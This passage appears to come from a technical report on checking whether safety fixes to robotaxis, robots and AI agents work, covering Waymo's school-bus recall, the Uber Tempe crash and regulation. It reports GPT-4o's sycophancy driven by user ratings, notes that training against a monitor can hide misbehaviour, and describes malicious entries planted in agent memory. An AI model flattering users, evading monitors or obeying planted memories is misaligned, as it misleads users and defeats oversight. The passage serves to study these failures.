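In a simulation, engineers can vary only what they have thought to model. A simulation of the car alone would have missed the January 2026 violation that the NTSB reconstructed, because it would not have included the remote agent who gave the wrong answer.

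Engineers then run the revised system on the full set of earlier cases, including old incidents and a sample of ordinary trips, to look for regressions. If they keep revising until every case passes, they may fit the software to those cases, and a perfect score is then weak evidence of how it will handle new situations. They can reduce this risk by holding some cases back, as Chen and colleagues did with one of their benchmarks. Old recordings also become less useful as the software changes, because replays diverge from the recorded events sooner.

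### Running the new version silently

Next, the new version can run on working vehicles without controlling them, which engineers often call shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and records what it would do while the old version drives. This exposes it to situations that nobody put in the simulator, as often as they occur in real driving.

Suppose the two versions disagree at 60 of 5,000 stopped school buses. At ten, the old version set off too early and the new one would have waited. At the other 50, the new version would have kept waiting after the bus had switched off its signals. The revision therefore causes a delay five times as often as it corrects the original fault. The operator also learns how many stopped buses its cars meet, which it will need later to interpret the incident rate.

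In a silent run, the new version's actions aren't carried out, so the old version's actions still determine what both versions see next. If the new version would wait too long behind a bus, the test won't show the queue that its waiting would cause. An agent tested this way never receives a reply to an email it plans to send, because the email isn't sent.

### Releasing to part of the fleet

Other road users can react to the new software only once it is driving. Releasing the update to only some cars limits how many people it can harm if it is bad. If the operator chooses those cars at random, the cars still running the old software also serve as a comparison group, because they drive in the same weather and meet the same buses in the same weeks.

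Waymo installed its school bus hotfix in increments over 12 days. Its recall report to NHTSA lists 12 citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the whole fleet would have received about three citations during the rollout without the update, too few to tell whether updated cars committed fewer violations. The gradual rollout could still have revealed a serious new fault, such as cars failing to leave bus stops.

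Waymo could instead have updated a random half of the cars. If the repair worked perfectly, every new citation would go to a car in the other half. If the repair did nothing, the chance that the first five citations would all go to that half is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the cars without the update would have needed about six weeks to collect five citations, and Waymo would have been knowingly running faulty software near children. Operators can shorten such a trial by counting a more common event, such as any forward movement while a stop arm is out.

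A more gradual approach ties each expansion of the deployment to the evidence so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator starts with a small deployment and uses its record of failure-free operation to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. As the bound rises, the operator can deploy more widely.

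### How long a clean record has to be

Once the whole fleet has the revision, the operator watches the incident rate. A period without incidents may mean the revision worked, or it may be luck.

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate *r* per unit of exposure, the chance of seeing none in *n* units is about *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* units without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Exposure can be measured in weeks or miles, but it is best to count encounters with the situation in which the failure can occur, here a stopped school bus.

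A 90% reduction from 1.7 citations a week would leave 0.17. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.17 gives about 18 school weeks without a citation, provided the cars meet stopped buses as often as before. Other reductions need very different amounts of time:

| Reduction to demonstrate | Remaining citations per week | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 18 |
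| 99% | 0.017 | 179 |

The time in the last row is about five school years. A single citation also lengthens the wait, because the upper bound after one event is about 4.7/*n*. Demonstrating a 90% reduction would then take 28 weeks instead of 18.

### Waymo's claim of no citations since March

The press reported on 9 November that Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. Austin recorded most of the publicly known violations, so its school calendar gives a rough measure of exposure. Austin ISD's calendars have 40 school days from 1 April to the end of the 2025–2026 school year and 53 from 18 August to 6 November 2026. That is 93 days, or 18.6 five-day weeks, out of 31 calendar weeks.

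The 12 citations came in a period with 33 school days, or 0.36 a day. With none in 93 days, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 93 = 0.032 a day, which is 91% lower. Allowing for chance in the original 12 as well lowers the reduction to about 90%. The claimed period is therefore just long enough to support a 90% reduction if exposure was equal in both periods. This calculation assumes that all 12 citations came from Austin, which the recall report does not confirm.

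Waymo's exposure to stopped buses in Austin probably changed as its operations there grew. It had more than 100 cars in the city when its whole fleet numbered about 2,000 (Molla, *Google’s Waymo now has 2,000 autonomous cars in service*). By April 2026 it had 300 there, and its service area had grown from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) gives 577 registered vehicles in May, but for the whole of Texas. If the Austin cars met twice as many stopped buses a day as in autumn 2025, the same clean record would support a reduction of about 96% per encounter.

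Other changes may have reduced exposure. In August 2026 the district introduced hub stops (Shen, 2026, *New Austin ISD bus routes*), and it also restored neighbourhood stops for middle schools (Shen, 2026, *Austin ISD restores neighborhood bus stops for middle schoolers*). If these changes halved encounters from August, the data would support a reduction of about 88%.

The clean record is weak evidence for the November 2025 hotfix, because the record began more than four months after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The district recorded 19 violations in the 57 school days up to 14 November, and at least six in the 71 school days from 18 November to the end of March. The rate per school day therefore fell by at most 75%. If the rate had then stayed the same until November 2026, a period of 164 school days from 18 November 2025, the chance that all six violations would fall in the first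 71 days is (71 ÷ 164)<sup>6</sup>, or 0.7%. Something else therefore probably changed around March, possibly a later update, the cars' exposure or the way people recorded violations.

### Citations and violations

In Austin, a violation leads to a citation only after several steps, and it can be dropped along the way. The school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. The footage goes to a contractor, BusPatrol, which filters it before the police decide whether to issue a citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The notice then goes by post to the car's owner.

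If only half of all violations lead to citations, the upper bound on violations is twice the bound on citations. The percentage reduction stays the same, though, as long as that share does not change.

Bus drivers can also reduce violations without any improvement in the cars. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's school district urged its drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop. A driver who lets the robotaxi pass before extending the stop arm may prevent a violation even though the software hasn't changed.

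It also takes time to discover violations. On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD told Waymo that it had learned of three more since 18 November, but the latest of the 19 violations had happened on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin. Any claim of a clean record is therefore least certain for the last few days before it is made.

### A revision after an unusually bad month

Suppose a fleet averages four incidents a month and nothing about it changes. By chance, about one month in 20 will have eight or more. If the operator revises the software after such a month, it can expect four incidents the next month even if the revision did nothing, so the rate will appear to have fallen by at least half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It occurs here because the operator is comparing against a month chosen for being unusually bad, and such a month is unlikely to be followed by another.

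Austin's citation figures can be misread in a similar way. FOX 7 Austin reports that 98% of cited drivers did not receive another citation. Passing a stopped school bus is rare for most drivers, so most of them would probably have avoided a second citation even if the first had no effect. The figure is also not a fair standard for Waymo, because the citations for all its cars go to a single owner.

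Waymo's engineers traced the increase in school bus violations to a software change, so the increase was probably not all due to chance. But the 12 citations in seven weeks may have been somewhat more than the fault would average over a longer period, which would make any later improvement look larger than it was.

After a bad month, an operator can install the update on a randomly chosen half of its fleet. Both halves had the same bad month, so both should return towards the average, and any difference between them beyond chance comes from the update. If the operator has already updated every car, it can compare the new incident rate with the rate over a longer period before the bad month.

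Human drivers in Austin offer another partial comparison, since the same cameras record them passing the same buses. If human drivers' citations halved after the district moved its stops, Waymo could not credit its software for a similar fall in its own citations. This comparison does not correct for changes in the number of Waymo cars.

### How often repairs are faulty

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) reports that between 14.8% and 24.4% of sampled repairs for faults found after release in four large operating systems were incorrect and affected users. These repairs are old and most robots' software is very different, so the figures are only a historical guide. Recall reports don't provide a comparable rate for robotaxis. More violations followed Waymo's school bus and freeway updates, but at least some had causes that the updates did not address.

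Even a rough estimate of how often repairs are faulty helps to interpret a passed test. Suppose one repair in five is faulty, and the tests catch 80% of the faulty ones without rejecting any good ones. Of 100 repairs, 84 would pass, and four of those, about 5%, would still be faulty.

### What earlier mileage still proves

An operator may have driven millions of safe miles before an update, and whether those miles still count as evidence matters most for rare harms. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States. By the 3/*n* rule, a robotaxi fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, the same figure as in a widely cited RAND study. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so this would take more than two and a half years at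 that pace. If every update reset the count to zero, the company would probably never reach 275 million miles.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much of the old evidence can carry over. In Bayesian inference, assessors start with a degree of belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. Normally they have to state how likely they think every possible failure rate is, which is hard to justify. In the conservative version, they state only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable full set of beliefs that fits them.

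Suppose that before road testing, the assessors are 90% confident that version A of the software has a death rate at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, they assign the remaining 10% to a rate just above the human one. Software with that higher rate would still have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. After 69 million miles without a death, the weight on the higher rate falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.047, while the weight on the low rate falls only from 0.90 to about 0.89. The assessors' confidence is now 0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 0.047), or 95%. If they had started with only 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million miles to reach 95%.

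The company then releases version B. The miles it needs depend on how confident the assessors are that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 10 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 85 weeks |

If around a fifth of repairs are faulty, 80% may be a more realistic starting point than 99%, although a faulty repair does not always make a system worse. Waymo's August 2025 release was in wide use for only about two months, so a version may be replaced long before 85 weeks have passed.

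In the last row, B needs more miles than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that A's 69 million miles relied on strong direct evidence that A had met its safety goal, whereas for B the assessors have only the belief that it is probably no worse than A. If the assessors tested B from scratch instead, they would need 69 million miles if they could make the same direct case for B, or 275 million under the simple rule if they had no prior evidence at all.

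More miles on A do not always increase confidence in B's safety, because an extraordinarily good record eventually makes it more plausible that A was exceptionally safe and that B is worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that assessors often either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. The paper applies a conservative method to the same car in the same city as winter turns to summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so operators cannot apply this 12% ratio after a revision.

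*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim is about. It says that reusing evidence from another version is probably infeasible for learned components, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough. This is persuasive after retraining, which can break many cases that the old version handled correctly, but less so when engineers have only swapped two rules and can work out when the system will behave differently.

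It can be hard to tell which kind of change an update is. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users, and that change caused the school bus fault. Assessors who were 99% confident that the release was no worse would have asked for 19 million more miles without a death. The cars could have driven those miles without revealing the fault, because it caused no collisions.

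## How incident data can teach the wrong lesson

Any record an operator keeps will miss something. A count of deaths, for example, would have missed Waymo's school bus fault. Engineers use the record to decide what to repair, so if it leaves out some failures or exaggerates others, their figures can improve after careful revisions while the system stays almost as dangerous as before.

### Repairing only what gets recorded

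Suppose a fleet has 200 separate faults, each of which causes one failure a month. A hundred are type A, such as sudden braking, and the monitors catch 90% of the resulting failures. The other hundred are type B, such as rolling slowly past a school bus, and the monitors catch only 10%. In the first month the log therefore contains 90 type A failures and 10 type B failures, and the engineers repair the faults behind all 100.

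That leaves 10 faults of type A and 90 of type B. The next month the monitors catch nine failures of each type, so the log shows 18. Logged failures have fallen by 82%, but real failures have fallen only by half. If the engineers keep repairing everything they detect, the averages continue like this:

| Month | Real failures of type A | Real failures of type B | All real failures | Logged failures |
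|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 81 | 82 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 73 | 73 | 7 |

By the third month, about nine failures occur for every one logged, up from two at the start. A manager who sees only the log might move staff to other work, even though almost all the remaining failures are of the kind the monitors miss.

Uber's self-driving unit had a similar gap in its data about the operators who supervised its test cars. Cameras inside the cars filmed them, but according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), managers checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. The investigators found no evidence that anyone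 had reviewed videos of the operator whose car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone.

Operators can estimate what they are missing by reviewing a random sample of trips, whether or not anything raised an alarm. If the fleet in the example makes 100,000 trips a month, reviewers who watch 5,000 of them in the first month can expect to find about ten failures. Only about five of those will be in the log, and nearly all the missing ones will be of type B. At five minutes a trip, the review takes 417 hours. Reviewers will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million trips, and they can't find one that the recording doesn't show.

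After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The system monitors operators on every trip instead of relying on tips, but an operator can face the road without paying attention to it.

Researchers have found that repairing a model by training it against a monitor can also make its misbehaviour harder to detect.

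### Frequent false alarms and a fatal crash

The Tempe crash also involved a design choice that reduced a common nuisance but made the car less able to handle a rare emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second when the software recognised an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

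The car's log gives these timings:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 44.6 to 44.8 | The classification changes between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; the software predicts no collision |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
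| 1.2 | 43.2 | It registers a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency; the delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had designed the software to brake hard only to prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe, so the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

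A rough calculation from these speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would not have changed much. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If the car had braked immediately within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both figures assume that the brakes respond instantly.

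The errors before the delay contributed more to the crash. Whenever the software changed the woman's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

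Uber's incident record may help explain why a delay seemed reasonable. Between September 2016 and the crash, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25, another vehicle hit the back of the Uber car, and no Uber car hit a person in any of the 37. Anyone who relied on that record would worry more about unnecessary braking than late braking. The NTSB does not say that Uber used the record when it designed the delay.

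Engineers can correct for misleading incident counts by weighting events by the harm they cause. Suppose a delay before braking prevents 1,000 needless hard stops for every real emergency stop it postpones. The delay looks very beneficial if engineers only count events. But if they judge one postponed emergency stop to be as harmful as 10,000 needless stops, the delay does ten times as much harm as good.

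But the weight of 10,000 is a judgement, and a log that contains no real emergencies can't show how often they happen. If there were only one real emergency for every 20,000 needless stops, the same weight would favour the delay. Engineers can partly avoid this choice by making false alarms less common. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and gradually removed the delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

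### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

An operator can also collect plenty of data that measure the wrong thing. Gallego's agents had this problem when they learned from visible reward alone, and OpenAI had it on a much larger scale with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People usually rate an answer soon after reading it, so the rating measures whether they liked it, and people often like being told they are right. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too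 much focus on short-term feedback.

Suppose, using invented scores, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.66. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. The ratings are the same in both cases, so an engineer who examined each signal separately would find nothing new.

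OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

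The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to let problems such as sycophancy and hallucination block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even minor updates and let volunteers try some models early. These changes make it easier to act on a suspicion, but someone still has to notice the behaviour, and testers' impressions can also block a good update.

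The rollback did not make GPT-4o safe. It still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it in February 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI had planned to retire it in August 2025 but kept it for paying users after a backlash. By the end, only 0.1% of customers, about 800,000 people, used it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February but let developers keep using it in their own products for the time being, according to Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026).

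Newer ChatGPT models seem to be safer and less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. An outside study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that might be delusional. At least 13 lawsuits allege that GPT-4o harmed people, but the reported cases alone do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

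OpenAI has also broadened its tests, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health benchmarks with simulated users. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content on anonymised traffic that resembled real use, although this did not measure sycophancy. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company's mental health scores measure whether the model broke a policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A model could therefore score well and still be of little use to someone in distress.

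### False records and planted ones

Agents that learn from their own logs can learn from incorrect records. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent tends to produce a similar output, whether or not the stored output was right. If the agent repeats an error and saves the new output, it has another incorrect record to learn from.

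The researchers compared four ways of adding to an agent's memory. One agent predicts a car's path, and another answers questions about medical records:

| What the agent added to its memory | Driving: success rate | Medical records: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Every run | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| Runs that matched the known right answer | 50.9% | 38.9% |

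Saving every run to memory made both the medical records agent and the driving agent perform worse than saving nothing. Having a language model select which runs to save helped the medical records agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with no new memories. The strictest selection worked best, but the researchers could use it only because they already knew the right answers. After a real incident, people often disagree about what the system should have done. A third agent, which identifies attacks on computer networks, scored between 60.0% and 63.3% with every method, so the effect of selecting runs depends heavily on the task.

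Deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. Suppose a faulty sensor leads a warehouse agent to write a rule that aisle 4 is unsafe, and the agent sends robots around the aisle for a month before an engineer deletes the rule. The log still contains thousands of successful trips that avoided aisle 4 and none that used it, so an agent that learns from the log could easily write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, but these don't show that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

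One proposed agent keeps its records but never saves the rules it draws from them. For each task, it either uses earlier records directly or writes guidance from them that it discards afterwards. In tests with three models on household, shopping and science tasks, it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. With Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, it succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for an agent that kept its rules. The records still reflect the old guidance, so the method does not completely stop errors from returning.

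This result seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, whose cloud agent did better with saved procedures than with full records. The tasks and the ways of choosing records differed, so operators probably have to test both approaches on their own agents.

Someone may also plant a false record deliberately. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a single malicious entry can influence an agent's behaviour for a long time, and that agents which save and reuse memories more readily are easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against malicious instructions in an agent's input do not cover attacks on its memory. Planted records are especially dangerous after an incident, when an operator may rush to turn new reports into rules or training examples.

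Operators can limit the damage by storing each record's source and the rules that were active when the system made it. If a source or rule turns out to be bad, they can find everything that came from it and remove or recheck it. But this may mean discarding a lot of genuine experience, and a trusted source can still be wrong, as when a remote agent gave a Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus.

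### When the revision changes the data

Even accurate records can become a poor guide after a revision, because the revised system encounters different situations. Once the warehouse robots brake from five metres, they seldom come within two metres of anyone, so new logs contain few examples of how they behave at close range. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing its braking delay. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform on faster roads.

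People also adapt to the system, and Atlanta's school district urged its bus drivers to do so around Waymo cars. Workers who learn that robots always stop for them might step out in front of the robots more often.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new data, the model may predict an even higher risk next time. Repeated retraining may or may not lead to a stable model.

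Suppose the warehouse software predicts how many times an hour people will cross in front of a robot, and the robots drive more slowly when the prediction is higher. Workers cross more often in front of slow robots. The real number of crossings is 10 plus some multiple of the predicted number, and each month the engineers retrain the software to predict the number they have just observed. The multiple determines what happens:

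| Month | Predicted, multiple of 0.5 | Observed | Predicted, multiple of 1.2 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With a multiple of 0.5, the change halves each month and the prediction approaches 20. If the software predicts 20, people cross 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 times, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With a multiple of 1.2, each change is larger than the last. In a real warehouse, the growth would eventually stop, perhaps because the robots could not go any slower.

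Their general condition for settling is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss that training minimises, and β limits how fast the slope of that loss can change. In the warehouse example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is the multiple, so the process settles if the multiple is below 1.

A prediction can be stable even when the outcome is bad. The warehouse software's prediction is accurate at 20 crossings an hour, but the robots now move more slowly than they did at the start, and people cross in front of them more often. The engineers might prefer to put up a barrier.

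Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. If every driver trusted a traffic forecast for a bridge, they would all avoid the bridge when it predicted a jam, leaving it clear, and all use the bridge when it predicted a clear road, causing a jam. A forecast that repeated the latest result would therefore be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same pattern, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

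In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining settles on a stable model in a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions as well as the latest one. Suppose the bridge forecast is the share of all past days with a jam, and drivers stay away whenever it is 50% or more. After one jam, the forecast runs 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, and its dips below 50% keep shrinking. But older data describe a system that no longer runs, so keeping them may slow the software's response to a real change.

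These results apply only loosely to robots and software agents. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but people may take months to change their habits. Neural networks also generally do not meet their condition on the loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces that condition with one on the network's predictions rather than its parameters, but if the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, it guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable model.

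Operators can sometimes measure how people adapt to a revision by keeping the old version on part of the fleet, but only if people can tell the two versions apart. If half the warehouse robots are revised to stop at five metres, the other half still stop at three, and they all look identical, workers will adjust to the mix and step out in front of both. The comparison will then not show the change in workers' behaviour, and the robots with the old software may become more dangerous than before the trial.

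## Reporting duties and permission to change a deployed system

An operator that discovers a fault from its own logs may have to report it to a regulator, and in some industries it also needs permission to release the fix. Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet without asking for approval. But a company that sells a program for reading X-rays may have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing it, even if the change corrects a mistake that has already harmed a patient.

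### Which robotaxi events companies must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. An event counts as a crash only if a vehicle hits a road user or property and causes damage, injury or death, or somebody alleges that it did. The driving software must also have been engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. For a robotaxi, the rules work like this:

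| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| The car knocks over a cyclist, who gets a bruise | Within five days |
| The car has a minor collision and one vehicle needs a tow | Within five days |
| The car swerves and allegedly makes another driver hit a fence, causing $5,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
| The car reverses into a post, causing $400 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
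| Another car bumps into it, causing $400 of damage | Never |
| The car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything | Never |

The deadline starts when the company hears about the crash from any source, including a news report, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

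Two Waymo cases show how much the definition of a crash matters. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened an investigation. The order did not require Waymo to report the September 2025 incident in which its car drove around a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA learned of that incident from the media and opened an investigation 25 days after it happened. By then, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, based partly on how many miles Waymo's cars had driven.

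NHTSA can require more than crash reports. In July 2026 it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to operate cars that do not meet some federal standards. As a condition, Zoox must also report inappropriate stops on roads, according to Carrier Management (2026).

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often did not follow up for several days, while companies had to keep staff available on weekends to meet the deadline. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash, as Waymo did in Santa Monica. NHTSA also stopped requiring duplicate reports and monthly reports with nothing in them. It now estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the reporting order, down from 31,319.

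### Recalls and recall queries

A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners and repair the defect for free. It does not need the agency's approval for the repair. Waymo's school bus recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, but NHTSA had no say in when or how Waymo released the update.

If NHTSA doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a recall query, as it did in November 2026 for Waymo's school bus update. *Part III Navigating NHTSA*, a guide from the law firm Honigman, says that complaints from owners whose vehicles still fail after the repair can trigger a query. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so these complaints have to come from schools, passengers and bystanders instead. NHTSA usually defers to the manufacturer's choice of repair and has to hold a hearing before it can force a different repair.

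NHTSA aims to finish a recall query within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, so this one would be due in early July 2027. The target for a preliminary evaluation is also eight months, but the evaluation of Waymo and school buses took almost 13, far longer than Waymo needed to write and install the hotfix. NHTSA may therefore finish judging a remedy long after the company has replaced it.

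NHTSA scheduled a workshop for 5 November 2026 on speeding up recalls, partly by getting more owners to have the work done (Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026)). Unfinished recall work is a serious problem for privately owned cars but hardly applies to a robotaxi company, which can update its whole fleet remotely. For robotaxis, finding out quickly whether the remedy worked is more important.

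### Permission to operate

A regulator that controls permission to operate can restrict a company before anyone agrees on the defect. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that California is one of the stricter states and requires multiple permits. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the dragging collision, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2026 it imposed a narrower restriction, banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. In both cases the company had to show that it was fit to return, so the DMV did not have to design a repair.

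California has also partly closed the gap for violations without a crash. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has allowed police officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. An officer still has to see or learn of the violation.

NHTSA has similar leverage over Zoox. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* says the agency will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* says a company starts under an initial authorisation and later asks for changes. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety issues. But a company whose cars already meet the federal standards does not need an exemption, so NHTSA cannot impose conditions on it this way.

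NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, on 26 June 2026 (Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). It now plans to set standards for how the vehicles behave, with tests to measure their performance. Morrison told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that manufacturers should be able to know for certain whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. It will keep handling individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

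### The EU's AI Act

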